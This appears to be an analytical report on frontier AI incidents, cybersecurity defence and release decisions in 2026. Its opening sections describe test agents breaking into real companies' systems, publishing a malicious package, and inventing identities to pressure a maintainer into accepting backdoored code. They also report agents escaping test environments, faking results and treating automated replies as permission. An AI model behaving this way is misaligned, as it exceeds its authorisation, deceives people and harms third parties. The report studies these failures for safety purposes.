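- Claude Opus 4.7 got into one company's systems in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its reasoning in all four eventually showed that it had recognised the system as real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so that it was available. Its reasoning included the remark that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation.
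- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic thought these incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" because Claude had been working from false information. This explains Mythos 5's conduct better than that of Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that it had reached a real company. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 had reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, so its instructions may still have contributed. OpenAI was blunter about its own case, calling its models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic also later acknowledged misalignment that its audits had missed.

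Other developers had similar problems. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration at Irregular had given OpenAI's models internet access too. AISI cited a Reuters report that a Meta model hacked another company during testing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

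Nearly all of these incidents happened before or apart from a public release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", as Axios reported. A company can cause harm even while testing whether a model is safe.

### What the UK institute found

The July test in which AISI's agents targeted real people is the best-documented case with models from two developers. AISI ran seven models on two versions of a simulated network, with 122 runs in total. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do without them.

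In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet: 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one Mythos 5 agent, which spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into an open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It had wrongly concluded that this would help with its task. The agent invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

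Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. AISI thought the difficulty of the task contributed, because faulty prompts had sometimes made the intended solution look impossible. But agents also took unauthorised actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. In a follow-up published in October, AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures and its own security failures had contributed to the incident.

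AISI then built a test that couldn't affect real people, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AI models simulated the whole environment, again with the filters off. AISI tested whether a model would attack software outside its task, as the agent in July had tried to do. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

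Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target after AISI rewrote the task to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. But it often requested permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated that as approval, even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automated. A real supervisor might have refused. AISI's main caveat was that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

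A model can behave better because it recognises a test, as may have happened in the blackmail test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model that mistakes the real world for a test may behave worse, as Mythos 5 did when it published its package. Developers therefore can't correct a test result simply by assuming that the model misbehaves more often in real use.

### Why the incidents don't rank the companies

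The counts from these cases come from very different conditions.

| Case | Models | Internet access | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | An internal OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Tens of thousands of agents | About 700 agents joined the attack |
| Anthropic's review | Claude models, three of them in incidents | Open by mistake in the incidents | 141,006 runs | 6 runs affected three organisations |
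| AISI's July test | Seven, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Open on purpose | 122 runs | 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs |
| AISI's simulation | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | Simulated | A set of simulated runs for each model | Complete attacks in 29.2%, 6.3% and 0% of runs |

The July figures are weak evidence of how often each model takes unauthorised actions. Such actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 Sol runs (3%), since both of Sol's actions came from one run. But the runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind. The faulty prompts may also have affected one model more than the other. The Hacker News called the result "a count, not a rate" and pointed out that AISI hadn't shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

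Test results depend heavily on how the test is run and what it counts. Anthropic's review found 6 cases in 141,006 runs, or about 43 per million, while AISI's test found a rate of 21% for Mythos 5, roughly 5,000 times as high. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, and its total covered several models and many runs without a working internet connection. AISI also counted failed attempts and gave its agents internet access. Differences this large between tests could easily hide a real difference between two companies.

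Differences in disclosure also distort the comparison. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for them. The two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything. A company that never searched its transcripts would have had a cleaner public record, whatever its models had done. Customers and regulators who ranked companies by the number of incidents reported would reward those that didn't look. METR acknowledged a related pressure, writing that it had considered whether its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate.

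A fair comparison would give models from several companies the same tasks, instructions, tools and working time, and keep the tasks secret from the developers. AISI's simulation did part of this for three OpenAI models. Adding Claude and models from less safety-minded companies would give much better evidence about whether protective intent leads to safer behaviour.

### Evidence that careful training helps

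Anthropic sees some encouragement in its three incidents. Only the newest model involved stopped when it recognised a real target, which is consistent with more advanced models behaving more appropriately. But Anthropic also warns that the incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison, and that even the newest model went further than the company wanted. Because each incident involved only one model, the difference could have come from the situations as much as from the training.

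OpenAI has reported a larger improvement. In its own test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Socket, a software security company, quoted these results in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* and objected that the launch announcement had left out less favourable findings by outside testers. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

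Both results could be correct. OpenAI may have trained Astra to avoid the kind of overreach its own test measures, without removing a tendency to attack in situations that look different from the test. Astra is also more capable, so it may finish attacks that Sol would have started and abandoned. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators would need to compare how often each model starts an attack with how often it finishes one.

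OpenAI qualified its results six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its account of the model's tests and risks. It added details about which evaluations it had built after training and how one of them related to the Hugging Face incident. It also warned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A developer can train a model on known failures and then show that they have become rare. AISI found information from earlier incidents useful for this reason, but said finding new kinds of failure is still an unsolved problem.

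The evidence is stronger for safeguards around the model. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated its cyber evaluation with the instructions and software from its public coding product, and the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. A separate model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the Hugging Face runs that OpenAI checked. Anthropic likewise said its standard safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents.

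These are the companies' own findings, but they suggest that a developer's choices can matter a great deal. If a hundredfold reduction held up in ordinary use, people could run the model a hundred times as often without more incidents. The reduction would not apply to runs in which the developer has removed the protection. Developers do this with their newest models to measure dangerous capabilities, so a careful company has to secure its laboratory as well as its product.

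More careful training can still increase harm if it makes a model safe enough to sell but not safe enough to benefit society. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the "dangerous valley". Suppose a release would earn a developer $20 billion, and a catastrophe would cost it $100 billion, which is everything it has. A developer that cares only about money will release the model if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%. If society would gain $50 billion from the release but lose $5 trillion in a catastrophe, the release is worthwhile for society only if that chance is below 1%.

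Safety research that lowers the chance from 30% to 10% would then lead the developer to release a model it would otherwise have withheld, at an expected net loss to society of $450 billion. Protective intent could make a large difference, because a company that puts the public first would wait until the chance fell below 1%. Training the model well isn't enough if the company uses the developer's threshold instead of society's.

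### Why a reliable model can help a criminal

A model that always does what its user wants may rarely take unauthorised actions, but it can still be dangerous, because a criminal user will authorise harmful ones. Making the model more reliable also makes it more useful to criminals, just as it does to legitimate users. The same improvement would help a hospital manage its records and help an attacker steal them. If a plan has ten steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the plan about 35% of the time. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the model will complete the plan about 90% of the time.

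In the two formulas, this training lowers the model's rate of unauthorised action but raises the chance that it gives a malicious user decisive help. Total harm falls only if the first effect is larger or if safeguards stop enough of the misuse. A developer that reports only how well its model follows instructions therefore leaves out the training's effect on misuse.

In an early example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible before training it to refuse harmful requests. Guest and colleagues report that a tester of the version without refusal training pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI, and that the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some of them. OpenAI never intended to release that version. Its helpfulness training had worked, but a model worse at following the tester's wishes might have been less dangerous.

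Developers try to prevent misuse by making the model serve the user only within limits they set. Guest and colleagues define alignment as acting as the developer intended, so if a developer forbids weapons research, a well-aligned model should refuse to help with it. If the developer's aims are good, better alignment in this sense reduces misuse. It is hard to make a model that is obedient enough to be useful but still refuses when a user hides a harmful request among innocent ones.

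This arrangement depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Guest and colleagues noted in 2023 that anyone with a model's weights could remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars and then use its skill at carrying out instructions for their own ends. They used the term "bad principal problem" for cases where the person or organisation that a model is aligned with wants to misuse it. Their example was a totalitarian government that uses well-aligned AI for mass surveillance, where better alignment would make the surveillance more effective. A company founded for protective ends could create the same problem if its leaders' aims changed or someone else gained control of it, because a model trained to follow its developer's wishes would be just as useful for the new aims.

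## Defensive models in cybersecurity and biology

Finding software flaws so that people can repair them is perhaps the clearest protective purpose of a frontier model. Attackers look for the same flaws in much the same way, so this ability is dual use. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its owner never intended, such as reading a hospital's records without a password. To find one, a person or a model reads the code, guesses where it might fail and builds an input that makes it fail. Defenders often carry out part of the attack too, by writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, because this is the surest way to prove that the flaw is serious.

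Attack and defence differ mainly in what happens after someone finds a vulnerability. Defenders have to tell the software's maintainers, who write and test a patch, and then every user has to install it. An attacker only needs to find one user who hasn't installed the patch.

A developer can't easily build a model with defensive cybersecurity skills but not offensive ones. Claude Mythos Preview, which is behind the most ambitious defensive project so far, is a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's cybersecurity ability to its strong coding and reasoning. Any company that trains a better programming model will probably get some of the same ability, whether or not it intends to.

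### Work that is harder to turn round

Some defensive work is much less useful to attackers. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended research that is "clearly defensive and not easily repurposed into offensive techniques", and gave threat detectors as an example. They excluded automated penetration testers, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

An intrusion detector, for instance, learns a network's normal activity and raises an alarm when something departs from it. An attacker with a copy could practise until they no longer set off the alarm, but the detector wouldn't get them into the network. Hendrycks and Mazeika had another reason for this work, which applies to AI companies themselves. Someone can steal dangerous AI systems if they are kept on poorly secured computers.

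Mythos Preview does not meet this standard. The argument for using it anyway is that a patch permanently removes a flaw, so even attackers whom no detector would have noticed can't exploit it, whereas a detector leaves the flaw in place.

Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI overall. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says the balance depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. It notes that a hospital or power company needs assurance that an AI tool is reliable before depending on it, and that no standard way of checking this exists. Attackers, by contrast, can use a tool that fails half the time. Refusing all requests about hacking doesn't solve the problem, because it also blocks defenders, and attackers can switch to open-weight models that nobody monitors.

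When the report came out in February 2026, AI had mostly made familiar kinds of attack faster and larger. One developer had reported an attacker who automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. But Bengio and colleagues thought AI systems still couldn't reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, a judgement that was soon out of date.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it didn't plan to release the model to the public. By then the model had found thousands of security flaws, nearly all without human guidance, according to the company. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without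 detecting it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Those examples come from the developer, but the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provides independent evidence. The institute first gave the model "capture the flag" exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

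These exercises test one skill at a time, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

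In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a rise from three to six could be luck. But Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the new version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had never completed it.

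The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute had also told the model to attack and given it network access. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The tests also suggest that Anthropic wasn't far ahead. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The institute then found that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. GPT-5.5 did worse than the newer Mythos Preview, but OpenAI was evidently close behind within weeks.

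### Who got the model

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders through Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said it restricted the model to give the software industry time to prepare, and the developer and blogger Willison (2026) accepted this reason in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

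Glasswing partners at first had to keep their findings confidential. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported that Anthropic let them publish a month into the project. This matters for defence because companies often depend on the same code and can't repair flaws they don't know about.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider programme with three levels of access. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes the lowest as covering work such as responding to incidents and analysing malware. The second adds authorised penetration testing, and the third covers tests on systems such as power grids and flight control. The step from the first level to the second is close to the line Hendrycks and Mazeika drew, except that all three levels use the same models and differ only in what the safeguards allow.

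OpenAI also combined a public model with trusted access. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to give defenders wider access with fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. Its approach differs from Anthropic's mainly in timing. OpenAI planned to offer Astra to paying ChatGPT users within days of the first customers getting it, so vetted defenders benefit mainly from fewer refusals. *Claude Fable 5* (Colinmaire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first partners had about two months before the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards.

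### Many flaws, fewer repairs

In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. By October the total had reached about 135,000 flaws of all severities, more than 33,000 of them serious. Anthropic believes the true number is at least five times higher, because only 33 organisations supplied figures.

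Repairs have been much slower. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported just over 9,300 patches released by October. The gap is largest in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, used Anthropic's public ledger to count repairs from Anthropic's own scanning of open-source projects.

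| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Flaws | Repairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| June | All flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| October | Flaws from 33 organisations and Anthropic's open-source scanning | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 | 7% |
| 2 November | All candidate flaws from open-source scanning | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

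The last figure makes the project look worse than it is. Anthropic hasn't yet made most of the 37,966 candidates public, so maintainers may have had no chance to repair them. The ledger also misses repairs. Garrity traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. But the trend is harder to explain in these ways. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates to the ledger and only 15 repairs.

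Anthropic said in May that fixes were slow because people have to confirm each flaw, report it, and write and distribute a patch. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate flaws by autumn.

Anthropic then began offering maintainers a free scanner that sends them findings without human review. This saves Anthropic's reviewers time but gives maintainers more to do. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 such reports weren't vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as minor and hadn't yet assessed the other nine. In Anthropic's May figures, by contrast, about 91% of the findings that experts had checked were real. One project is a small sample, but the difference shows the value of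 human review.

Garrity also doubts that the flaws were as dangerous as Anthropic suggested, because attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 he traced. That could be because few were useful to attackers, or because defenders repaired them first, which was the purpose of the project. The count is consistent with both explanations, and it excludes unpublished flaws.

Results were better where an organisation repaired its own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. This is some of the best evidence that a new frontier model helped defenders fix vulnerabilities sooner, because the same team had recently used an older model for comparison. But companies also used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in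 three weeks, so defenders could have made many repairs without a more dangerous model.

### What a head start buys

Restricting a model gives defenders a head start that lasts until attackers can use something as good. Open-weight models set a rough limit on that head start, since their developers can't enforce safeguards on them. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and the AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months for cyber tasks. Four months from 7 April was early August, and seven months was early November. These are averages for the field, so we can't infer from them when an open model will match Mythos Preview.

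Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of programs contains 1,000 serious flaws. Defenders find 900 of them in the first month, and maintainers then repair half of those still open every two months. The number of known flaws still open *t* months later is

900 × (1/2)^(*t*/2).

Three months later, or four months from the start, about 318 known flaws remain unfixed and 100 are still undiscovered. The table shows how changing one of the assumptions affects the results.

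| Head start | Flaws found in month one | Time to repair half | Known and open | Unfound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 900 | 2 months | 318 | 100 | 418 |
| 4 months | 1,000 | 2 months | 354 | 0 | 354 |
| 4 months | 900 | 1 month | 113 | 100 | 213 |
| 7 months | 900 | 2 months | 113 | 100 | 213 |
| 4 months | 900 | 3 years | 850 | 100 | 950 |

Finding every flaw would leave attackers with 64 fewer to use, but doubling the speed of repair would leave them with 205 fewer. Faster repair would also help as much here as three extra months of head start. A company that can't hold its lead for longer can still make it more useful by helping maintainers fix flaws faster.

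The three-year row is a pessimistic reading of the October figures. If defenders had repaired 7% of the flaws after about four months and continued at that pace, they would need roughly three years to repair half. Maintainers probably repair serious flaws faster than that, since they tend to start with those and a single patch can fix several. But in that row the head start makes almost no difference, however good the model is at finding flaws.

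The 100 unfound flaws may matter less than they appear to in the table, because attackers with a similar model might not find them either. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found for an unnamed security firm had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. At least one of those models must have found each of the rest, so attackers with a different model would probably find mostly the same flaws as defenders. This makes it more urgent to repair the known flaws.

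From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because it expects other models to find them too, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). A shorter deadline pushes maintainers to work faster and lets users protect themselves in other ways, but attackers also learn where to look. At the example's pace of repair, 35% of flaws would still be unfixed after 90 days and 71% after 30. The new deadline therefore helps only if maintainers work much faster or attackers would have found most of the flaws anyway. Anthropic will agree to longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

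A patch also protects only the people who install it. Attackers can often work out the flaw a patch repairs by studying what it changes, and AI makes this quicker. A burst of new patches can therefore temporarily raise the danger for users who update slowly.

### Biology is slower to repair

Biology has the same dual-use problem. A model that helps to design a vaccine has to represent how viruses work. Bengio and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which researchers took a tool for making molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, made it design more toxic ones. But an attacker in biology needs equipment, materials and practical skill, not just a computer. Defense is also slower than in software, because a vaccine takes far longer to test, manufacture and distribute than a patch.

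A head start therefore helps defenders less in biology, and how much AI helps attackers matters more. Bengio and colleagues found mixed evidence on this. One model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, but that was a test of knowledge. Most early studies comparing people with and without AI found little or no effect, though their samples were small and the models are now old. A more recent study by an AI developer found that AI helped substantially with harmless tasks that resemble steps in acquiring a weapon.

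In February 2026, Hong and co-authors reported a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five.

This is good evidence that the models of the time didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weak evidence about smaller effects, because so few people in either group finished. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, from about five people to ten, a trial of this size probably couldn't have distinguished the result from chance. We also can't learn from the trial how much AI helps people who already have training, or what models from late 2026 would do.

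Anthropic has tested a newer model, Mythos 5.2, with experts. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to plan a project in a specialist field. One of the two topics was bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important. The exercise had no comparison group, so the time saved is only the graders' opinion. The results suggest that AI now speeds up experts' reading and computation considerably, but they don't show whether it helps beginners with laboratory work.

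### Leaving out dangerous data

Developers can also try to make a biological model less useful to attackers by leaving hazardous data out of its training. A model that only refuses requests still contains the hazardous knowledge, whereas leaving out the data means attackers can extract less, even after the developer publishes the weights.

Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA from many forms of life, is the best-known example. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, which made the model much worse at handling such viruses. In later tests, further training on the missing kind of data restored part of that ability. Bengio and colleagues warn that many safeguards of this kind haven't been thoroughly tested.

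Excluding data from training still makes misuse harder, since an attacker needs the data, computing power and skill to restore the missing ability. It works best when the data are hard to get. But it also hinders defenders, because a model trained on little data about dangerous viruses is less useful for designing vaccines against them.

Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. A careful frontier company can protect its own general models, but an attacker may be able to combine a general model with another developer's specialised tool.

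Filters on requests have a similar drawback. Fable, the version of Anthropic's strongest model that anyone can use, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Researchers can apply for access to the less restricted version, Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two are the same underlying model, so only safeguards that the company controls keep the public from using its full abilities.

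### When defenders gain more than attackers

Whether a defensive model helps on balance depends first on how quickly defenders can act on what it finds. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits can pay for finding flaws and writing patches, but they can't pay volunteers to review those patches. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic later planned to shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting patches into use. In August, projects could also apply to a fund for repairs, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*.

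It also depends on whether building the model helped attackers get similar capabilities sooner. GPT-5.5's results suggest that a comparable model was coming soon whatever Anthropic did in April, which favours Glasswing, but they don't show how much Anthropic's earlier work had sped up its arrival.

In the long run, defenders benefit most if flaws become scarce, and Firefox offers some hope that they will. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with successive Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", but also that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. If every new model finds flaws that earlier ones missed, defenders need a new head start each time, and the company has to stay ahead of attackers indefinitely.

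Defenders do have one lasting advantage, since they can check code before anyone else runs it. If developers use strong models to remove flaws before release, attackers with equally strong models will find less. Companies that keep their source code private gain a little more protection. Bengio and colleagues note that models that do well with access to source code don't reliably do as well without it. Open-source projects lack that extra protection, and older systems that nobody maintains get neither benefit.

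In biology, the most promising defences can be put in place before a particular threat appears. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and better ventilation makes many airborne diseases less likely to spread, including ones nobody has identified. Bengio and colleagues list both, along with disease surveillance and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. A frontier model could help with some of the research, but most of the work is manufacturing, construction and raising money, and much of it can start without a more capable model.

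## Deciding whether, when and to whom to release a model

After training a frontier model, a developer can sell it to anyone, offer it to a few vetted users, keep it for internal use or store it securely without using it. A safety framework is meant to base this choice on what the model can do. Anthropic's decisions in 2026 are easier to follow than most because the company publishes a system card, a long account of its tests and reasoning, with each major release.

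### From tests to a decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. The assessment went roughly like this:

1. Staff and outside experts tested several versions of the model from different stages of training. One was a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model knows.
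2. Anthropic compared the results with the capability thresholds in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.
3. It chose safeguards to match. For weapons, these included classifiers (programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones) and protection against theft of the weights.
4. Specialists wrote up how the model changed the company's overall estimate of risk, and colleagues commented on the draft.
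5. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a post within Anthropic, made the final determination about the risk.
6. Anthropic monitors the model in use, pays people who find ways round the safeguards, and keeps measures ready for responding to new jailbreaks.

Some models get a shorter examination. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic judged the model no more capable overall than the earlier Fable 5 and relied partly on its assessment of that model. It may then skip expensive studies, such as trials that measure how much the model helps people with a task. This saves time, but if Anthropic underestimated the first model, it will probably underestimate the second too.

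### One threshold reached and one not

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind. Anthropic said it was hard to be sure whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, but treated it as if it had. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

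The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

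Six teams are too few to show that the non-specialists were better. If expertise made no difference, non-specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in five. But Anthropic was concerned that the non-specialists had done about as well as the specialists, since CB-2 is about replacing rare expertise.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and had poor strategic judgement, sometimes carrying out plans in which it had found flaws. Anthropic also expected the model to do less well in real laboratories than in short tests. However, it thought Mythos 5 was near the threshold and called the decision "much less clear" than for earlier models.

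The decision mattered less in practice because Anthropic added safeguards for advanced biology anyway. Anthropic admitted that it had favoured broad blocking over precision to launch sooner, which means some legitimate researchers lose access too.

Fable 5 also has classifiers to detect people trying to build their own frontier AI systems. Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up developers who might lack comparable safeguards. This is a rare attempt to limit a model's effect on the AI race as well as its direct misuse. It also protects Anthropic's business, and the company's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

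Safeguards on Fable 5 don't help if someone steals the weights. Anthropic thought a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's full biological abilities, for instance by theft. It still rated the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons as low, though higher than for any of its previous models.

Anthropic repeated the rice exercise with the next version, this time with five teams, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the non-specialists'. Anthropic and the organisation that ran the exercise agreed that non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. Anthropic still decided that the model hadn't reached CB-2, citing much the same weaknesses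 as before. No expert who tried to plan an attack with the model rated its help as equal to that of a world-leading expert.

### Who checked the judgement

Outsiders contributed evidence about Mythos 5, but Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and drew the conclusion. The consultancy Deloitte assembled a panel to look for biological dangers, the British AI Security Institute tested the model's cyber abilities and safeguards, and METR examined whether it could automate AI research. Anthropic said that outside testers' findings feed into its launch decisions, but none of the testers had a veto.

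The system card lets outsiders dispute the reasoning behind a release. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release an earlier model, but wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that its process "is breaking down". His review of the July release, *Claude Opus 5*, disputed some of the evidence that the model was less capable than a human researcher. In one experiment, the model did nothing for eight hours. Mowshowitz objected that a sensible user would have noticed and tried again, so the failure revealed little about what a skilled person could get the model to do. But he published after the release, as critics who depend on system cards usually have to.

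METR's findings show how much the depth of an outside check matters. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. In June and September, it said that it saw no such doubling and that METR's testing was consistent with this. METR's 11-week study then found close to a doubling overall. AI may account for only part of that, but the estimate was uncertain enough that Anthropic could already have crossed the threshold.

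### From no release to open weights

A developer has more choices than releasing a model or not, and each leaves some ways for it to cause harm.

| Choice | Who can use the model | Can the developer withdraw it? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store it unused | Nobody | Yes | Theft of the weights |
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and its AI agents | Yes | Theft, unauthorised actions, faster development of more dangerous models |
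| Trusted access | Vetted outsiders too | Yes | All of these, plus misuse by a vetted user or someone who steals an account |
| Public interface | Anyone who passes the account checks | Yes, but not what people have already learned or made with it | All of these, plus jailbreaks and accidents among many more users |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | No | All of these except theft, which is no longer necessary, and anyone can remove the safeguards |

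A developer can combine these choices, as Anthropic did when it put one model behind a public interface and offered vetted users a less restricted version. It can also move down the table over time. Moving back up, from public to trusted access, is possible but disruptive.

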